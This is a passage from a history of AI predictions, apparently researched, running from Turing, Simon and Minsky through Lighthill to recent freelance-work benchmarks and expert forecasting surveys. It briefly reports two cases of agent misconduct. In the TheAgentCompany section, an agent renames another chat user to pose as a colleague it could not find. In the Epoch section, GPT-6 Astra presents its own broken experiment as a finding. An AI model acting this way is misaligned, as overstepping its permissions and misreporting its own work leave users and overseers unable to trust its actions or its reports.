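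Marcus and Davis cited Davis's own tests of an OpenAI model as evidence against the hope about text. The model appeared to treat the Earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the moon, and it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. They also cited clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora, in which a person fails to blow out a candle or tear a sheet of paper properly, as evidence against the hope about video. All these models are now several generations old, so the examples no longer show what the best systems get wrong. Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection, noting that newer models had already stopped making GPT-3's particular mistakes. They replied that any one example can be fixed but new ones "keep rolling in".

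That reply is fair, but it would be true of any system that ever makes a mistake, including people. The claim needs to include how often the errors occur. If careful testers have to look ten times as hard each year to find a ludicrous error, the problem may be disappearing even if they never run out of examples. Neither a list of failures collected by critics nor a list of successes collected by a company can show whether the problem is shrinking or staying the same size.

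They also predicted that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, would not work well until there was major progress in common sense, which might require "wholesale revisions" in how researchers approach AI. Programmers now give substantial tasks to agents built on language models, and no such revision took place. Marcus could answer that the models acquired some common sense along the way, or that programming needs less of it than housework does. With the first answer, he would give up a good part of his case against learning from data. The second is plausible, since a program either runs or doesn't, and an agent can try again until it does.

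The planning results of 2026 are harder for him to explain, because he and Davis say the weakness lies in reasoning about things and their properties, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its planning tasks. But those tasks stated everything needed to solve them, while common sense is mostly about what a description leaves out.

One test they discuss does leave things unstated. *TheAgentCompany*, from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, gave agents 175 office tasks, and the best agent, using Claude 3.5, completed 24%. The score is as dated as the models, but the failures show that errors people blame on a lack of common sense can be very different from one another. One agent had to write its answers to a file called answer.docx. It wrote plain text, although any office worker would take the file extension to mean a Word document. The agent was missing a fact that a model can learn from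 examples. Another agent needed to question a particular colleague on the company's chat program but couldn't find him, so it renamed a different user to match. This agent had the facts it needed about the software, but changing the name didn't help it reach the person who could have answered its question.

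## Predictions that machines would do any human work

Alan Turing, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made broader forecasts than those about chess, translation or pronouns. Turing predicted that machines would converse on any subject, Simon that they would do any human work, and Minsky that they would do nearly everything the intellect can do. Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. Simon's and Minsky's deadlines passed decades ago, and machines still fail at most of the work Simon had in mind. Since 2025, however, they have begun to complete a measurable share of the work people do at a computer.

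### Turing's five minutes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which one is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

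Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning. These figures are part of his forecast, not the test itself, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes, though people often quote them as the pass mark. He was predicting that machines would fool interrogators in at least three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten if the interrogators guessed at random. He was far more cautious about a harder test with no questions barred, saying in a 1952 BBC radio discussion that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance.

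Turing thought the machine would need a memory of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could fill the memory in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the closest test of the forecast and first released their results in 2025. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the three-party design, in which the interrogator chats with two hidden participants at the same time, one a person and one a program. After five minutes the interrogator had to choose the person. The results were:

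| Program | Interrogators took it for the person | Interrogators chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a character | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, not told to play a character | 21% | 79% |

The first two programs, which were told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, easily met Turing's figure of 30%. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 passed for the person in only 36% of games, which is still above Turing's figure.

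The results of other tests depend on the conditions. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified the model correctly 60% of the time, but two minutes is less than Turing allowed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The margin of error is wide with so few games, but even its upper end, about 65%, is below Turing's 70%. Speech is harder to fake, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026) people who judged spoken dialogues between a person and a machine were right about 84% of the time.

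Turing's forecast was about typed messages, so it has come true, though the date depends on which test counts. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges at an event in London. This met the literal terms of the forecast 14 years late, but few researchers were impressed, because the character excused poor English and ignorance. Judged by Jones and Bergen's results, the forecast was about 25 years late. Turing's memory estimate was much too low for the programs that passed convincingly. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which at the usual 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the space he allowed. He was right, however, that teaching a machine would be quicker than writing everything into it.

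The main objection to the test is that it measures imitation. Jones, in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, attributes the models' success to their tone, directness, humour and fallibility. A program that instantly solved a hard equation would give itself away, so it does best by hiding some of its abilities. ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, scored slightly better than GPT-4o, although it is clearly the less capable program. The researchers who ran the Finnish test add that judges may often be wrong because the machine is skilful or because they are poor judges. Fulfilling Turing's forecast is therefore weak evidence of how much human work a machine can do.

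Turing also expected that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In both 2000 and 2026, people still disputed whether machines could think.

### Simon's twenty years

Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

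The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would still have. Simon expected comparative advantage to decide this. For example, a machine might complete 100 tax forms or dig four flower beds in a day, while a person might complete five forms or dig one bed. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to dig a bed it could complete 25 forms, compared with only five for the person, so it makes sense to leave the digging to the person. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in manual work in rough surroundings, some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

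Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. That goes too far, because comparative advantage can leave jobs for people even when machines are better at every job. Simon also separated the two claims, introducing the first with "Technologically" and the second with "Economically". The context does show that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment, though the sentence alone might suggest he was.

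The technological claim was plainly false by 1985. The commercial successes of that period were expert systems. The best known, R1, was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but it could only work out the configuration of computers that customers had ordered. The economic claim has held up much better, since humans still do most rough manual work and face-to-face services.

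### Minsky's generation and the Life interview

In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was more definite in 1967, when he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so Minsky's 1967 forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but chess was only one compartment of intellect, and no program of that year could hold a sensible conversation or summarise a newspaper article. Minsky died in 2016, before any machine came close to what he had described. His forecast is still easier to defend now than Simon's, because it covers only the intellect. A defender could cite machine translation and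 the machine-checked proofs of 2026 as evidence that Minsky was wrong only about the date.

The most extreme statement attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal.

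Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, recalled that his group never demonstrated anything to Darrach because they were changing computer systems when he visited.

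It is harder to establish what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. The earliest similar remark by McCarthy is from 1977, when he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and estimated five to 500 years. Both records date from after the field had become more cautious. Minsky published the 1967 forecast himself, so it counts against him, but the magazine quotation should not.

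### Were the optimists typical?

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made predictions similar to Simon's and Minsky's. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", meaning it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design better machines until people no longer needed to work. In 1962 he guessed this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess back sixteen years, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

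The first known survey suggests that such views were common but did not represent the majority. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports the answers, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

- 27% said within 20 years, or by 1992.
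- 32% said in 20 to 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022.
- 42% said in more than 50 years.

The first group was wrong, and so was the second, unless one sets a very low standard for adult intelligence. The third and largest group could still be right. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident people were, so someone who thought 1990 was barely more likely than 2050 counts the same as someone who was certain of 1990.

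The survey also came too late to show what researchers thought when Simon and Minsky made their forecasts. By 1972 the US government had cancelled its funding for machine translation, and several lines of research had stalled. Some of the 67 respondents might have given a much earlier date if asked in 1965. But most early papers made no forecast at all. Probably a confident minority published dates, and later readers assumed the whole field agreed.

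After about 1973, hardly anyone predicted when something like human-level AI would arrive. A search for individual forecasts found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of that boom, at which Drew McDermott worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster.

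### Lighthill's assessment

The most influential contemporary judgement on these hopes came from an outsider, James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Britain's Science Research Council had received a growing number of applications for AI funding and asked him for an independent opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) was based on two months of reading and correspondence.

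Lighthill divided AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that recognised speech or proved theorems. Category C was using computers to study the brain. Category B, between them, was building robots that imitated human abilities without replacing anyone, which researchers justified mainly by what it might contribute to the other two. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain research. He thought the work on robots was so discouraging that it called into question whether AI was a single field.

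Lighthill blamed one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. A thousand facts form about 166 million groups of three, and ten thousand form about 167 billion. A program that has to try combinations may therefore work on a small example and fail on a realistic one. According to Lighthill, programs avoided this problem only when programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, which he saw as a serious setback for anyone who hoped for general methods.

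"Able and respected scientists" were still optimistic, writing to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing earlier predictions with results before believing new ones. He was right to doubt those dates, since neither development had happened by then.

McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, objected that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited authors but not specific papers. He also thought Lighthill's three categories left out the main subject of AI, the study of problem solving, whether in a brain or in a machine. The second objection is stronger because it explains why Lighthill saw only a "bridge" in what AI researchers considered their central work. AI researchers also already knew about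 the combinatorial explosion, since the Dartmouth group had known in 1955 that trying every possibility was hopeless.

Lighthill's own pessimism was only partly justified. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques. He thought learning from examples was feasible in speech recognition only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and doubted that translation programs would ever be versatile enough to sell. He had assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge by hand, but learning from very large numbers of examples overcame all of these difficulties. His remark that successful programs depend on human intelligence still applies in a way, since a language model learns from what people have written.

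His report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

### Paid work at a computer

Simon's claim is easier to compare with the present if mental and physical work are considered separately. The most direct evidence on mental work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced a benchmark of real freelance projects. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630.

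An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The percentage of projects that pass is the automation rate. The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch, or six projects. About eight months later, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the leading scores were:

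- GPT-5.5: 6.3%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 8.3%
- Claude Fable 5: 15.8%, or about 38 projects

All three of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026.

Part of the increase came from a more generous test setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 on computing per project, while the newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. Still, the models clearly improved. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, although its crudely rounded prongs would not have satisfied a professional.

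The same project descriptions show why people have to grade the work. One client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An automated judge that the researchers tried gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score people gave it.

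A score of 15.8% may underrate the models' breadth, because one person attempting all 240 projects might also fail most of them. Hardly any freelancer could complete both the ring and the animated advertisement. But Simon wrote "any work that a man can do", so the right comparison is with someone who does each job for a living. By that standard, his forecast was still false in mid-2026, more than forty years after its deadline, even for work that needs no body. The benchmark also leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients, one of the kinds of work Simon expected people to keep.

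A high score is less informative here than a low one. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks of this kind are too well defined and self-contained for success on them to imply that a machine could take over a whole profession. Employees often have to work out what needs to be done, which a freelancer's client has already decided.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, such as designing graphics and planning research. It marked the results by the standards that staff apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This figure overstates how close they were to replacing staff, because the work on every task would have needed revision or a fresh start.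 In one experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

The staff removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models become good enough at each one, so automation in any particular job would look slow for a long time and then fairly sudden.

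*Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. This suggests that clients are paying people to work with AI. However, both companies have an interest in that conclusion. A client who gets a logo from a chatbot may also never post a project, so the budgets of posted projects don't measure how much work has disappeared.

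### Moravec's paradox

Physical work has followed a different course. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

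Others had earlier seen signs that abilities common to animals and people would be hard to build into machines. In 1962 Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby Newton would be mostly a matter of expense. Lighthill reported that researchers had found hand-eye coordination unexpectedly hard, even the kind an octopus can learn. In 1978 McCarthy said domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

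Moravec explained the pattern by evolution, which has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition that people do slowly and badly. Seeing and grasping seem simple because they happen without conscious effort. This explanation fits symbolic AI especially well, because programmers can write down the rules of algebra but not how they recognise a friend's face or adjust their grip on a wet glass.

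If that was the obstacle, then machines that learn from examples should have overcome it wherever there were enough examples. They largely have in perception, where programs now recognise speech, handwriting and everyday objects well enough for ordinary commercial use. Movement has lagged because good examples are scarce. Language models can learn from billions of pages that people have written, but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers during tasks such as washing dishes.

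Driverless cars support this explanation better than the evolutionary one. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel, which requires fast perception and movement. But companies could collect enormous amounts of driving data, and a car has to avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to handle nearly everything around it, including objects that bend, spill and break.

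The best-documented household robots date from 2025. In April, the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, though not always successfully. This was an advance on robots that worked only in a familiar laboratory. In October, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid robot called NEO, and offered to have an employee operate it remotely for chores it couldn't do alone. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, an operator controlled everything she saw it do, and it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

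When a person operated the robot remotely, supplying the perception and judgement, it could load the dishwasher, so its body was good enough for the chore but its software was not. Even then it was very slow, which suggests that better software alone would not make it as useful as a person. These results are at least a year old, and agents' success at freelance projects increased about sixfold in eight months, so robots may perform better in late 2026 than they did in 2025.

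The paradox in its original form also doesn't fully explain how machines perform at desk work. Models that score almost perfectly in difficult mathematics still fail at most freelance projects, although the paradox suggests that machines should do well at anything that needs only reasoning. Some of those failures fit Moravec's pattern, since transcribing music and testing a real-time game both depend on perceiving something as it happens. But GPT-6 Astra was also bad at planning useful experiments, which takes no hand-eye coordination.

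Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks requiring judgement. A program can check a proof or a piece of code automatically, so developers can train a model on millions of them, but no program can check in the same way whether a ring is tasteful or a kitchen is clean. This difference explains the results of 2026 better than a division between mental and physical work does. If engineers could simulate a kitchen accurately enough to train robots in it and score their work automatically, household work would start to resemble the tasks that machines already do well.

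## Expert forecasts since 2016

Simon and Minsky expected too much too soon, as did most people who published dates in their time. Forecasts made since 2016 are easier to check, because researchers have put the same questions to hundreds of people and published the answers. Machine-learning researchers and experienced forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at language and mathematics, while many forecasts about robots, driverless cars and the automation of whole occupations have still been too early.

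### Eighteen milestones from 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began the longest-running series of surveys with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey asked when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI.

The table below lists the 18 milestones in the paper's main timeline. Grace and colleagues chose them because a short label could describe each one accurately, and they did so before anyone knew the results, so the selection does not favour either side. Each forecast is the year by which respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of success.

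Most of the results come from Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*. "Not by 2023" means he counted the milestone as unmet, though a later system may have reached it. The Atari entry and the two mathematics entries rely on claims by AI companies.

| Kind | Milestone | Forecast | First reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and music | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 |
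| | Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| | Do telephone banking | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| | Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| | Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |
| | Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2022 |
| | Compose a Top 40 song | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| | Write a best-selling novel or story | 2049 | Not by 2023 |
| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | 2025 |
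| | Routinely prove publishable new theorems | 2059 | Perhaps 2026 |
| Games | Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| | Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| | Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed (2020?) |
| | Beat the best at Go with as little practice as they had | 2034 | Not by 2023 |
| Physical tasks | Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
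| | Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Not by 2023 |

The mathematics forecasts were furthest off. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best student scored 90. This was 25 years earlier than forecast. If the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 hold up, the research milestone could be more than 30 years early, although it is still to be shown that AI can produce such results routinely and that they are publishable in a top journal. Gelernter made the opposite error in 1960, when he expected interesting new theorems within three years.

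The physical tasks, by contrast, took longer than forecast. The forecast for folding laundry was 2022, but the first convincing demonstrations came later. In October 2024, for instance, Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes from a dryer, but much more slowly than a person. Three tasks are a small sample, but when the journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author looked at the full list in 2023, they also saw that language, including programming, had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

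### Why the list is hard to grade

Alexander was at first amazed by how accurate the 2016 forecasts were. He counted six milestones that arrived earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue. He especially admired the forecast for school essays, which he gives as 2023 and calls "exactly right". But the paper's own figure for essays is 9.6 years, or 2026, which would make the forecast three years too late. The difference probably comes from how the survey asked its questions. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, while Alexander seems to have used only the first.

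Shortening a milestone's description can also change the test. In Alexander's list, a robot has to fold laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey required only the quality and speed of the median clothing store employee. His list describes the Atari milestone as beating the best human players, but the survey named professional game testers. In 2020 DeepMind reported that Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores, set by a professional game tester, on all 57 games in the usual test. A strict grader could still say that this does not cover "all" Atari games, because Atari published hundreds.

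Even a careful grader may be inconsistent. Alexander marked speech transcription as achieved in 2022 in his first table, but as unachieved in his second, which covers the next survey. The milestone requires a machine to transcribe speech with many accents and a lot of noise as well as a typical human can, and people can reasonably disagree about whether 2022 software met that standard.

By late 2019 DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of active players, but the survey's milestone requires a system to win at least half its games against the very best players. DeepMind then turned to other problems. The survey had asked when the milestone would be feasible, which is hard to establish because the people most likely to reach it had stopped trying.

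The wording can also make a milestone too easy. The milestone for explaining a program's moves only requires an explanation that a layman finds concise and complete. A language model can pass by writing a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the program chose the move.

### The survey just before ChatGPT

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT came out a few months later. According to Alexander, judges decided it met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

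Respondents also overlooked things that had already happened. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the typical answer in 2022 was that a machine would be good enough to win the World Series in 2027. Programs had written simple sorting code in 2021, but respondents expected this in 2025.

Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that came later. This comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest forecast was for 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. Stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones at most would be expected to arrive that early.

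He suggests that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds right: a few for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one, and about fifty for something remote. Someone who always says "six years" would be right in 2016 about an event in 2022, but badly wrong in 2022 about an event three months away. The data partly fit this explanation. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical predicted date moved later by three years, halfway between no change, as expected if people had kept to the same dates, and the six years expected if they had kept giving the same number of years.

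Mathematics was an exception. Respondents moved their forecast for AI success on the Putnam competition 24 years earlier, to 2027, which was only about two years too late.

### Forecasters with scores to protect

Forecasting tournaments, unlike surveys, reward accuracy, which should encourage people to think harder about their answers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

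The forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, although that result could be due to chance.

The last two kinds of question may be poor measures of AI progress. Prieto points out that the official list of the fastest supercomputers mainly covers machines used for scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

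The forecasts were not especially good, despite the prize money. About 70% of them scored better than an answer that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely, which would score zero. Metaculus's average score on AI in this tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all its numerical questions. The tournament's questions may have been harder.

Forecasters sometimes made enormous errors about benchmarks. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Piper and her co-author recount that it covered two tests, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

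| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower than theirs. He learned from this, and his forecasts for July 2023 were much more accurate. He had given a 41% chance to a MATH score lower than the actual one, and a 66% chance to a lower MMLU score.

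In the second half of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. The institute asked participants when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the tournament's AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems.

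Both groups in the same tournament also forecast that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Within a year, in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which was already above the low end of that range.

### Better on benchmarks, worse on money

By 2025 some forecasters had caught up with the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, whom the website AI Digest had recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about the technology than most researchers. They made these forecasts for the end of 2025:

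| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
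| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because such scores would suggest that a model could carry out real attacks.

The revenue forecast was more surprising, because respondents underestimated the result by nearly half despite their enthusiasm for AI. This was partly because the starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure would have been about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, which was at the high end of the growth respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion.

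These people volunteered because they followed AI closely, so their record does not show that researchers in general had improved. A more representative panel still seems to have been too cautious in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert expected the highest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while people were still answering the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

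### Radiologists, cars and AI 2027

Forecasts that AI would take over whole jobs have often been too early. In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

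Hinton's forecast about reading images may have been nearly right. Software can now find some kinds of abnormality as reliably as a specialist, and many hospitals use it. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and discuss the result with other doctors. Hinton's recommendation to stop training radiologists applied to the whole occupation, and a hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff.

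Promises about self-driving cars were more specific. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. Tesla's robotaxis carried their first paying passengers in June 2025, in one part of Austin, with an employee in each car. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system.

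The technology worked, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. The mistake was to treat an impressive demonstration as nearly a finished product. A car that completes 99 out of 100 trips can look impressive in a demonstration, but a taxi company running a thousand trips a day at that rate would have ten failures daily. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more careful. They expected machines to outperform human truck drivers by 2027. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without drivers in 2025, so that forecast might be only a little early.

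Forecasts of human-level AI, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), have also begun to miss their dates. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Musk said in late 2024 that an AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Near the end of that year, the best agent could do only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

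The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by five researchers at the AI Futures Project, is more useful to grade because it includes measurable intermediate predictions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the researchers checked these in February 2026 and found progress at roughly two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that rate, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 50, ending in mid-2029. The researchers moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

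The AI 2027 forecasters deserve credit for grading themselves, but their dates have not been very stable. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) describes their December 2025 model, in which an AI that can do nearly all software development by itself typically arrives in May 2031. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, put a similar milestone in 2028. By their own assessment, the scenario predicted progress too early, but the superforecasters of 2022 were much further off about the mathematical olympiad.

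### When experts expect human-level AI now

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of researchers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042. But they answered in December 2024, before most of the progress described in this history's later chapters. Only 10% of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the survey invites researchers who publish at certain conferences and those companies now publish less there.

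Other groups give very different dates, partly because they are answering different questions:

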